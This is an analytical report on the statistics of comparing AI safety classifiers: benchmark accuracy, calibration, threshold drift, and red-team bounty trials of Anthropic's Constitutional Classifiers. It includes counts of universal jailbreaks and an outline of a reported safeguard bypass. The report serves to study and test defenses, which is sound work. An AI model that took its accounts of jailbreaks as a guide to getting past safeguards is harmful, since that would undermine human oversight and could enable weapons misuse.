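Guard models are safety classifiers that developers release or sell for screening chatbot traffic. An operator looking for a replacement will usually start with published comparisons of them.

### Ten guard models on 1,445 prompts

In November 2025, Young compared ten classifiers from Meta, Google, IBM and other developers. Most of the 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts came from public collections, and Young wrote 145 for the study. Each model judged every prompt once. Young resampled the results 10,000 times to get bootstrap intervals for accuracy. The table shows the three leading models and two weaker ones.

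| Model | Accuracy | 95% interval | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | 85.3% | 83.4% to 87.1% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard 7B (Allen AI) | 82.8% | 80.8% to 84.8% | 78.0% | 91.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 81.0% | 78.9% to 83.0% | 77.1% | 88.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | 62.4% | 59.9% to 64.8% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 48.4% | 45.9% to 51.0% | 21.8% | 97.3% |

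The confidence intervals for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard overlap, but McNemar's test gave a p-value below 0.001. The number of prompts each model classified correctly differs by about 36. With that difference, a p-value below 0.001 means that one model was right and the other wrong on at most about 120 prompts.

The test was therefore large enough to separate the two leading models, but this does not show that either would suit a live service. Qwen3Guard flagged 8.8% of the harmless prompts. At that rate, the example service would have about 88,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

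The wording of a guard model's instructions can matter more than sampling error. Young ran five of the models on all 1,445 prompts with seven different instruction templates. Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%, but ShieldGemma 2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Two other models sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it, in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. The figures for the weaker models also need some caution, because the text of the paper gives a miss rate of 12.5% for Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, while the main results table implies 50.1%.

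### The fall on newly written prompts

Qwen3Guard classified 91.0% of the 1,300 public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the 145 new ones, a fall of 57.2 points. Newcombe's method for independent samples gives a 95% interval of 49 to 65 points. The new prompts fall into nine categories, and prompts in the same category may be similarly difficult. An intra-class correlation of 0.1 would widen the interval to roughly 42 to 70 points, but chance still couldn't explain the fall.

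Some models' accuracy fell partly because the mix of prompts changed. Of the public prompts, 800 are harmful and 500 are harmless, while the new set has 135 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones. A classifier that flagged everything would be 62% accurate on the public prompts and 93% accurate on the new ones. A classifier that rarely flags anything will be much less accurate on the new set, even if its recall is the same on both.

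Young's totals are enough to bound the change in recall, because at most ten of a model's correct verdicts on the new prompts can be for harmless prompts. The rest must be for harmful prompts that the model flagged.

| Model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Change in accuracy | Possible change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | −57 points | −62 to −53 points |
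| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | −46 points | −48 to −39 points |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | −38 points | −40 to −31 points |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | −26 points | −3 to +6 points |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | −10 points | −12 to −3 points |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | −7 points | −5 to +4 points |

The three leading models caught far fewer of the new harmful prompts, but Llama Guard 3 8B caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets. Its 26-point fall in accuracy comes almost entirely from the shortage of harmless prompts. Young suggests that Llama Guard 3 1B or Granite Guardian 3.2 5B may be better choices where new attacks are likely. But each flagged more than a third of the harmless prompts, which barely lowers accuracy on a test where 93% of the prompts are harmful.

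Young suspects contamination, meaning that the leading models' training data included the public prompts, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. At least two other explanations are possible. Young wrote the new prompts in styles expected to get past the models, so they may be harder. Some may also fall outside what the models are meant to flag. The published examples include a plea for a late refund, which few safety policies would count as harmful. The annotators agreed closely on the labels (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but a guard model may follow a different policy from theirs. More prompts of the same kind would narrow the interval without showing which explanation is right. A better experiment would reword the public prompts without making them harder and compare recall on the two versions.

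### Rankings on other datasets

In May 2026, Harsh and colleagues compared 14 classifiers on a much larger set. With 43,393 harmful examples, the interval for Qwen3Guard's recall is only 83.6% to 84.3%. The choice of reference label affects the results far more than sampling error does. Most of the labels come from Perspective scores with a cutoff of 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.3, Qwen3Guard's recall is 71% and its precision is 97%. With a cutoff of 0.7, its recall is 92% and its precision is 34%. The five leading models kept the same order at every cutoff, apart from one tie.

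An overall score can hide a serious weakness in a small part of the test. On the 154 prompts from StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests, Qwen3Guard caught 84, while each of the next four models caught all 154. These prompts make up 0.4% of the harmful examples, so they hardly affect the ranking, but they are enough to estimate Qwen3Guard's recall on such requests at between 47% and 62%.

Qwen3Guard came first in both studies, and the larger Llama Guard models were near the bottom of each. Other results differed widely between the two. NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard caught 77% of the harmful examples in the larger study and 45% in Young's. Qwen3Guard flagged about 46% of the harmless examples in the larger study, which counted "controversial" as unsafe, and 8.8% in Young's. The two studies also used different sizes of Qwen3Guard.

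OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies content according to a policy that the operator writes, shows an even wider gap. The 20-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 38.0% in the comparison by Harsh and colleagues. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the same version, given policies adapted from OpenAI's own, scored 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set and 79.9% on ToxicChat, a set of real prompts from a public chatbot demo. The models also ranked differently on these two datasets, with GPT-5-thinking scoring about three points below both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard on the moderation set and one to two points above them on ToxicChat.

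In *GUARDSET-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guard models on more than 100,000 examples from eight domains, including finance, law and social media. They extracted over 1,000 safety rules from official policies, used language models to write examples that break each rule, and then generated harmless counterparts on the same topics. Four models each had the highest F1 in at least one of the 12 areas the paper reports. The table shows F1 for five models in four of those areas.

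| Model | Messaging | EU AI Act | Law | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard (using GPT-4o) | 76.8 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 49.0 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 56.6 | 76.4 | 55.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71.1 | 67.9 | 80.2 | 63.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 49.7 | 47.8 | 62.2 | 51.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 5.3 | 56.6 | 39.0 |

Across all 19 models, the rankings for messaging and for the EU AI Act are similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.84. The same six models rank highest in both, but within those six the correlation is −0.6. LLM Guard, for example, ranks first for messaging and sixth for the EU AI Act. A benchmark from another domain can therefore help an operator rule out poor candidates, but it is a weak guide for choosing among good ones. An operator that replaced Llama Guard 2 with Llama Guard 4 would gain 12 points of F1 on messaging and lose 42 on the EU AI Act.

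The results also cast doubt on Llama Guard 3 1B, which had the highest accuracy on Young's new prompts. On the messaging and law examples, about half of its flags were correct, which is what random flagging would achieve on a set that is half harmful.

Whether a model makes more false positives or more false negatives can even differ between evaluations. In the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, ShieldGemma had the highest precision (82%) but caught only 45% of the harmful examples. On *TRACE*, the ShieldGemma models had much higher recall than precision for requests, reasoning and answers.

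Rankings are more stable when the models' scores are far apart. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models and guard models on about 200 examples from each of seven benchmarks, half of them harmful. Halving the number of examples or dropping any one benchmark barely changed the ranking. The five ranked models had average F1 scores from 44% to 82%, so a small test could separate them.

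But the ranking alone isn't enough to choose a model. Gemma 2 9B ranked first, missing 7.5% of harmful examples and flagging 27% of harmless ones. Qwen2.5 7B ranked second, missing 26% and flagging 15%. At those rates, Gemma would catch 186 more harmful exchanges a day than Qwen in the example service, but it would also raise about 121,000 more false alarms, or about 650 for each extra harmful exchange caught.

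An average over benchmarks depends on how much weight each one gets. The main score in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a 2026 comparison by Artificial Analysis, is the average F1 on three equally weighted datasets, although ToxicChat has 5,083 prompts and XSTest only 450. Each XSTest prompt therefore has about 11 times as much influence as a ToxicChat prompt. More than half of the XSTest prompts are harmless requests written to look suspicious, so the average penalizes a model for a kind of false alarm that may be uncommon in ordinary traffic. Artificial Analysis ran the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, whose Nemotron models are among those ranked, but says it conducted the analysis independently.

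### Scores and thresholds on new data

A classifier's scores are well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured this for nine guard models on 12 datasets. They sorted the verdicts into 15 bands of confidence and compared average confidence with accuracy in each band. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of verdicts in each band.

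The same model's error varied widely across test sets. WildGuard's error was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 harmful prompts, and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation set. The first Llama Guard's error ranged from 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation set to 68.1% on the harmful requests in HarmBench. Several models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence, whether or not they were right. Liu and colleagues also found large differences depending on which chat model wrote the answers, but those subsets contained only 33 to 69 answers each, so some of that variation is probably due to chance.

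Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides the model's raw scores by a constant chosen on labeled examples. Liu and colleagues chose the constant on XSTest and applied it to all the datasets. For requests, WildGuard's average error fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and Llama Guard 3's stayed at 16.1%. Hu instead chose the constant on half of the pooled examples, and on the other half it reduced the error of six general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The models differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the correction works best on data similar to what it was fitted on. Temperature scaling also doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't make a classifier better at separating harmful from harmless content.

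Poor calibration need not matter to an operator who sets the threshold by its measured false-positive rate, but that threshold may not carry over to new traffic. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond AUROC* for five detectors, four of which use a chat model's internal signals. They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to harmless prompts from real users.

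One of these detectors, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on the chat model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model flagged more than 5% of prompts. The small calibration set was not the main cause of these high rates, since MTK had a lower false-positive rate when Tehabsim and colleagues set its threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat instead of Dolly.

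With a threshold set on about 1,000 real prompts, MTK had a false-positive rate of 3.2% to 5.4%, close to the target, but caught fewer attacks. For the version that uses Llama 2, average detection across 12 types of attack was 57.0%, down from 96.5% with a threshold that flagged 23.6% of harmless user prompts.

The same problem affects classifiers of images and text. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) reports that thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate on one benchmark produced an average rate of 5.1% on new examples from that benchmark and 19.5% on examples from another. An operator should therefore set the candidate's threshold using its own traffic, even if the supplier recommends one.

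### What each benchmark could detect

The next table lists the size and class balance of the main test sets. The counts for the standard benchmarks come from Liu and colleagues, except those for ToxicChat, which come from Artificial Analysis. The last column shows the smallest non-inferiority margin that each set could support with 80% power and a one-sided error rate of 5%. The calculation assumes that examples are independent and that the incumbent and candidate are equally good but disagree on 12% of harmful examples, the median that Singh found for pairs of language models.

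| Test set | Examples | Harmful | Share harmful | Smallest margin for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 100 | 100% | 8.6 points |
| Young, new prompts | 145 | 135 | 93% | 7.4 points |
| XSTest | 450 | 200 | 44% | 6.1 points |
| Aegis, test prompts | 359 | 233 | 65% | 5.6 points |
| HarmBench, test prompts | 239 | 239 | 100% | 5.6 points |
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | About 360 | 7% | 4.5 points |
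| OpenAI moderation set | 1,680 | 522 | 31% | 3.8 points |
| Hu | 1,398 | About 700 | 50% | 3.3 points |
| WildGuardTest, prompts | 1,725 | 754 | 44% | 3.1 points |
| Young, all prompts | 1,445 | 935 | 65% | 2.8 points |
| Artificial Analysis | 7,232 | About 1,300 | 18% | 2.4 points |
| Harsh and colleagues | 79,331 | 43,393 | 55% | 0.4 points |
| Kang and colleagues | Over 100,000 | About 50,000 | About 50% | 0.4 points |

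Only the two largest sets could support a margin of 2 points. Two versions of the same model may disagree on only 6% of harmful examples. In that case, the margins would be about 30% smaller, and the 1,300 harmful prompts used by Artificial Analysis would also be enough for a 2-point margin.

The figure for Kang and colleagues is optimistic because many of their examples illustrate the same rule. With 1,000 rules, 50 harmful examples for each and an intra-class correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size would be about 8,500 and the smallest margin would be about 0.9 points.

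Most of these sets are even less suited to measuring false alarms. The earlier margin of 0.1 points on the false-positive rate required about 25,000 harmless examples, and again only the two largest sets contain that many. All the harmless examples in the comparison by Harsh and colleagues come from a single text collection, RealToxicityPrompts, and those in the set by Kang and colleagues come from language models. An operator would do better to draw harmless examples from its own traffic.

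Kaur found similar limits in eight test suites for chat models. If a model produced harmful output on 1% of prompts, the suites would have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting an improvement that halved this rate. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model, but the largest suite has 2,100.

### How benchmark prompts differ from user prompts

Kaur also compared the wording and meaning of prompts from two attack benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One measure used shared words and the other used embeddings, which represent a sentence's meaning as a list of numbers. By either measure, prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another (0.18 to 0.19) as to the user queries (about 0.06).

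AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022, depending on the measure) as they were from the user queries (0.014 to 0.020). Similar results on both would therefore not show that a classifier works on user traffic. The similarity of the prompts within each benchmark also suggests that its effective sample size is smaller than its number of prompts.

The user queries cover ordinary use, which seriously limits their value for judging recall. An attack benchmark should differ from ordinary questions, and it could still resemble the attacks that a service receives. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could show whether it does. The comparison is more relevant to false alarms, since almost all harmless traffic is ordinary use.

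### What a larger sample would have fixed

Some benchmark comparisons used too few examples to confirm the differences they reported. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for safety in AI agents that operate computers, gives paired bootstrap intervals for the difference in accuracy between guards. GPT 5.1 scored 3.1 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5, plus or minus 6.2 points, so either could be better. If the true gap is 3.1 points, a test would need about eight times as many examples to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The same sample was large enough to show that Gemini 3 Pro Preview was better than GPT 5.1, with a difference of 16.6 points, plus or minus 5.9. OpenAI also notes that a 0.1-point gap in its moderation results was not statistically significant.

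A larger calibration sample also reduces the risk of setting a bad threshold by chance. For one type of attack on Llama 2, MTK caught 11% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%. If an operator sets the threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4% to 8.4%, even if the prompts are representative. The detector could therefore catch nearly all of these attacks or very few, depending on which prompts were sampled. With 5,000 harmless prompts, the range would narrow to about 4.4% to 5.6%.

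More data from the same source would not have prevented the largest errors. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that protectai-v2, a widely used detector, had an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data. On 200 unseen examples, its F1 was zero because it caught none of the harmful ones. *GuardNet* attributes this to memorization, although the same result could occur if the detector and the benchmark define an attack differently. Adding more public examples to the test set would only have narrowed the confidence interval around the perfect score.

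The 57-point fall that Young found and the thresholds that failed on real users' prompts are also problems of test data, whichever explanation of the fall is right. Both effects are large enough that a small sample of new prompts or real users' prompts would have revealed them. If Qwen3Guard had caught 7 of 20 newly written harmful prompts, the confidence interval for its recall would have been 18% to 57%, far below its result on public prompts. If MTK had flagged 12 of 100 harmless prompts from real users, close to its lowest rate on ToxicChat, the interval would have been 7% to 20%, which excludes the intended 5%. An operator with a limited labeling budget should therefore check a candidate on a few hundred examples from its own service before paying for a larger benchmark.

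## Red-team trials with few successful attacks

Red-teamers, like real attackers, keep changing their prompts until one works, whereas a benchmark's prompts are fixed. Companies may pay them a bounty for a successful attack. A trial can record hundreds of thousands of queries but only a handful of successes, and its statistical power to compare two classifiers depends mainly on the number of successes.

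Anthropic has published several red-team trials of its Constitutional Classifiers in which few attacks succeeded. It trains these classifiers on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards on most questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

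### Four systems and 21 vulnerabilities

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, each meant to improve on the one before. The previous generation checks requests and answers with separate classifiers. The exchange classifier, which reads the two together, was meant to catch more attacks but cost 50% more to run. The last two replacements were largely meant to reduce that cost. The two-stage system cut it by a factor of 5.4, and the production version cut it roughly eightfold again by using a probe (a very small classifier that reads the chat model's internal signals) as its first stage.

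In each round, red-teamers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about such weapons. A language model graded the answers against a list of key points taken from an unguarded model's answers. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew out answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the unguarded model's score.

The published comparison gives rates without confidence intervals. All intervals and probabilities given here for these trials, including the intervals in the next two tables, are calculated from the published counts. The calculations use the Poisson distribution, which describes how many rare events occur if they arise independently at a constant rate. The exact limits are the Poisson equivalent of Clopper-Pearson limits.

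| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The rates fall or stay level at every step, but all four intervals overlap. Overlap is a poor test of whether rates differ, so the next table gives intervals for the ratios. A ratio above 1 means the old system had the higher rate.

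| Replacement | Old rate divided by new rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation to exchange classifier | 2.1 | 0.5 to 19 |
| Exchange classifier to two-stage | 1.0 | 0.1 to 6.2 |
| Two-stage to production version | 1.7 | 0.2 to 82 |
| Previous generation to production version | 3.7 | 0.6 to 157 |

The exchange classifier could be 19 times as good as the previous generation, or only half as good. The two systems had 15 vulnerabilities between them, so the effective sample size for this comparison is 15 rather than 921,000. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries. If the systems were equally vulnerable, each vulnerability would have a 24.5% chance of being in the exchange classifier, which would have two or fewer about a quarter of the time.

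The second replacement has the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues report that the two-stage system's rate matches the exchange classifier's, and the two estimates are almost identical. But the confidence interval is wide enough that the two-stage system could be up to ten times as vulnerable, so the result wouldn't pass a non-inferiority test with any margin an operator is likely to accept.

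### Detecting a halving

Suppose two systems receive equal numbers of queries and the new one has half the old one's rate. Each vulnerability then has a two-thirds chance of coming from the old system, instead of one half. With a one-sided error rate of 5% and 80% power, the total number of vulnerabilities needed is

(1.645 × √(1/4) + 0.842 × √(2/9))² / (2/3 − 1/2)² ≈ 54.

If red-teamers find 18.7 vulnerabilities per million queries in the old system and half that in the new one, they need about 1.9 million queries per system to find 54 vulnerabilities across both systems. The production round averaged about 114 queries an hour. At that pace, each system would need roughly 17,000 hours of red-teaming, ten times what the production version received.

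The required number of queries grows as the classifiers improve. Detecting a halving of the two-stage system's rate takes about 4.1 million queries per system, and detecting a halving of the production version's rate takes about 7.1 million. If the new system had a tenth of the previous generation's rate, about eight vulnerabilities in total would be enough to confirm the improvement, which would take only about 390,000 queries per system.

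The actual comparison between the previous generation and the exchange classifier had very little power. Given 15 vulnerabilities in total and those numbers of queries, the difference would have been statistically significant only if the exchange classifier had none. A classifier with half the previous generation's vulnerability rate would have none about 10% of the time.

### Why a query is not a trial

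These calculations underestimate the number of queries needed, because they assume that attacks succeed independently. Red-teamers learn from each refusal, so their later queries are usually better informed. Someone who finds a weakness may also use it in several successful attacks. If this clustering doubled the variance of the counts, detecting a halving of the attack success rate would take 3.8 million queries per system instead of 1.9 million.

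The rate per query also depends on how attackers work. If one participant had sent the exchange classifier another 200,000 scripted queries with no chance of succeeding, its rate would have fallen from 8.8 to 4.7 per million even though the classifier hadn't changed.

Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who used the program for other purposes. This filter is sensible, but it makes the denominator depend on the classifier being tested. A weaker classifier refuses fewer queries, so more of its users may fall below the 5% threshold, and counting fewer queries would make its rate look higher.

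An adaptive campaign counts as one trial. For a repetition to be independent, Kaur requires it to start from the beginning with a different operator or random seed and share nothing with the earlier attempt. Campaigns also differ in how well they separate acceptable systems from unsafe ones. Kaur describes a method that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones. Five failed campaigns with this method lower the odds that a system is unsafe by a factor of about 7.6, which is less than the single failed campaign did in the earlier example.

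Counting campaigns makes the sample much smaller. If 10% of campaigns succeeded against the incumbent and 5% against the candidate, a test would need about 340 independent campaigns per system for 80% power. Few bounty programs have that many serious participants, though the 10% is only an illustration.

### What else changed between the rounds

The rounds also differed in which model the classifiers guarded, and more queries would not correct for that. The previous-generation classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange and two-stage systems guarded Claude Opus 4, and the production version guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect the difference between the first two models to matter much, because earlier work found that the whole system's robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

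For the two-stage and production rounds, they replaced four of the eight questions and gave red-teamers sample questions with the grading lists for them. They also raised the top reward to $35,000 and changed the pay scale to give more for universal attacks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. Better preparation and higher rewards should have made the later systems look worse. Lower pay for partial attacks may have made them look better by discouraging attacks that answer six or seven questions, which still count as high-risk vulnerabilities.

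Some attackers had taken part in earlier rounds. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that participants in one bounty program would move to the next, which tested Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Opus 4. Their experience would again make the newer system look weaker. The published counts are not enough to determine whether these influences cancel out.

An operator could avoid most of these problems by running the incumbent and the candidate at the same time. The operator would guard the same chat model with each, randomly assign red-teamers to one or the other, and use the same questions, rewards and grading for both. There might still be too few successes to detect a halving, but a difference would be easier to attribute to the classifier.

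### Hours to discovery

The time needed to find an attack also seems to measure robustness. In the trials by Cunningham and colleagues, red-teamers found four attacks on the previous generation that got answers to all eight questions, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found only one such attack on the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. The five high-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took an average of 33 hours each, and the one found in the production version took 30.

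The 100 hours come from a single attack, so they are weak evidence of how long the next attack would take. The averages also leave out everyone who tried and failed, and the times are the participants' own estimates.

Cunningham and colleagues note that the production version had the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. This could be simply because it had only one vulnerability, since the minimum tends to be shorter when there are more discoveries. If discovery times followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 hours for every system, the fastest of 13 discoveries would take 2.3 hours on average, the fastest of five would take six hours, and a single discovery would take 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that measures other than the rate per query depend more strongly on the amount of red-teaming.

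Total effort is more informative than time per success because it includes failed attempts. Red-teamers found one vulnerability in the production version in an estimated 1,736 hours. Even if that estimate is right, the exact confidence interval runs from one vulnerability in about 310 hours to one in about 69,000.

### The case for the new design

Anthropic said publicly in January 2026 that the exchange classifier had cut successful jailbreak attempts "by more than half". That is the point estimate, but the data are also consistent with no improvement. Anthropic's researchers had designed the exchange classifier to stop known attacks on the old system, though, so an improvement was plausible before the trial began, and the case for the new design doesn't rest on this ratio alone.

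All three newer systems judge the whole exchange, so their results can be combined. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. The previous generation's rate was 2.3 times as high, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 6.5. This is considerably stronger evidence than the first comparison, but it combines rounds with different rules, and the interval still includes 1.

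Even fewer attacks answered all eight questions, and their number also fell, from four to one and then to zero in the last two bounty rounds. If the production version were as vulnerable to such attacks as the previous generation, all four would still have occurred on the previous generation about 37% of the time, because it received far more queries. The corresponding figure for the two-stage system is 9%.

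Recorded attacks provide a more precise comparison for the last replacement. Cunningham and colleagues ran several classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had kept out of the training data. They set every classifier to the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations. Combining the probe with a small external classifier let through the fewest attacks, fewer than either alone or a pair of external classifiers that used more compute. The combination worked well partly because the probe's scores agreed less with the external classifier's than the two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

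This paired test uses thousands of examples, so it has much more power than the bounty counts. One weakness is that the researchers chose each classifier's weight in the combination using the same test data, although equal weights worked nearly as well. A more serious one is that the recorded attackers were trying to defeat other systems, and attackers facing the new one would adapt.

The newer design is probably better than the old one, but the overall evidence doesn't establish by how much. It also doesn't rule out a substantial loss with the two cheaper replacements.

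### A clean bounty program and a public demonstration

Tests of an earlier version of the classifiers had already shown how much a finding of no successful attacks can depend on who is attacking and what counts as success. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bounty program for a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The program offered up to $15,000 for an attack that got answers to ten forbidden questions. Of the 405 people invited, about 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. They submitted 113 reports, none of which had answers to all ten questions with half the detail of an unguarded model's.

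Sharma and colleagues estimated the effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the trial's denominator was uncertain by a factor of more than two. They calculated the estimate from usage logs and calibrated it against participants' own reports, and they warn that this calibration may have made the estimate too high.

Its count of successful attacks depended on how success was defined. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions with half the detail, but none contained fully detailed answers to more than five. The high-risk threshold in the 2026 trials, at least six of eight questions answered with half the detail, is closer to the first standard. One report also seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Excluding that report makes sense when judging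 the classifier but not when judging the deployed system, because an attacker could exploit the same error.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. It reported 339 participants, more than 300,000 interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with an attack that Anthropic considered borderline. In *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the bounty company HackerOne gives the same counts and says that the other two used several separate jailbreaks. The number of people who passed the first level was also 339, which suggests that the participant total leaves out anyone who didn't pass it.

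The two results are statistically compatible. At the demonstration's rate of one universal jailbreak per 339 participants, a program with 183 participants would find none about 58% of the time. If the rate is calculated per hour of effort instead, that probability is about 28%. By the rule of three, finding none among 183 participants only implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1.6% of similar participants would succeed.

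The conditions also differed. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and Anthropic had since developed a less restrictive version. The demonstration graded answers automatically, so participants learned quickly which attacks worked, whereas most participants in the bounty program could retry only once after feedback. Anthropic notes that real attackers would have no such grader, and that a company could update its classifiers during an attack, which Anthropic deliberately did not do in the demonstration.

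The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic found that regrading would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. Among 300,000 interactions, even that small error rate could matter when the result is a count of four, so Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth.

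### The two-stage system and outside experts

The reversal was clearer for the two-stage system. In an earlier abstract, Cunningham and colleagues presented the system as a production-grade defense and reported that no attack in more than 560,000 queries had gotten it to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. According to a footnote in the January 2026 paper, expert red-teamers outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

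A larger bounty program of the same kind might not have found these attacks. With no universal jailbreaks in 569,000 queries, the upper limit on their rate was about 5.3 per million queries, but that limit applies only to the kinds of people and methods in the program.

Kaur recommends measuring how often a red-team method succeeds against a system known to be vulnerable. Published results allow a crude version of this check on three systems with known universal jailbreaks: the previous generation, the exchange classifier and the two-stage system. Bounty rounds found universal jailbreaks in the first two but not the third. If a round therefore has a two-thirds chance of finding a universal jailbreak when one exists, a round that finds none divides the odds that one exists by three. But three systems are far too few to estimate that chance reliably, and the exact confidence interval runs from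 9% to 99%. The estimate is also likely to be too high, because the bounty rounds are how two of the systems were found to be vulnerable.

Anthropic said in January 2026 that no red-teamer had yet found a universal jailbreak for the production version. The production version received only about a third as many bounty queries as the two-stage system, so its clean record is weaker evidence than the two-stage system's, which outside experts overturned.

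### The Fable 5 classifiers

Anthropic used a similar two-stage design for the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, a public bounty with about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours of effort produced two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks and no universal jailbreak. This rate of 20 per million can't be compared with the previous generation's slightly lower rate for weapons questions, because the tasks and the definition of success are too different.

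The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made faster progress. Within a few hours it had a jailbreak for single requests about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days it could get the model to take several harmful steps in a row, but it didn't complete a long attack. In its launch announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that the institute had made progress toward a universal jailbreak. The institute warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by how much time and effort the jailbreaks took, because the testing was brief and it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of task.

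An automated attacker can make comparisons easier because it repeats the same procedure on each system. In Anthropic's test, reported by SC Media, one such attacker had up to 400 turns per task and could backtrack when blocked. It succeeded in 5.4% of attempts against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. About a dozen independent campaigns per system would be enough to detect a gap that large. Anthropic cautions that most of the tasks were simple and unlike real attacks, so the result may not apply to skilled people pursuing harder goals.

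Within days of the launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as minor because less capable models could find the same software flaws. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. Once a technique is known, about 300 independent attempts without a success would be enough to support a block rate above 99%. Those attempts would not show whether the new classifier is better or worse than the old one against unreported techniques.

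## Estimating errors from samples of live traffic

A sample of live traffic contains the requests and attacks that a service receives, which benchmarks and red-team trials can only imitate. But live traffic has no labels, and almost all of it is harmless. The operator has to choose which exchanges to label, and that choice determines which error rates it can estimate.

### Why labeled flags don't show recall

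Flagged exchanges take the least extra work to label, because reviewers may look at them anyway. On the example service, labeling a random 1,000 of the 5,895 daily flags would find about 153 harmful exchanges and give a confidence interval for precision of 13% to 18%. Those labels can't be used to estimate recall, because the 100 harmful exchanges that the incumbent misses are among the 994,105 it didn't flag.

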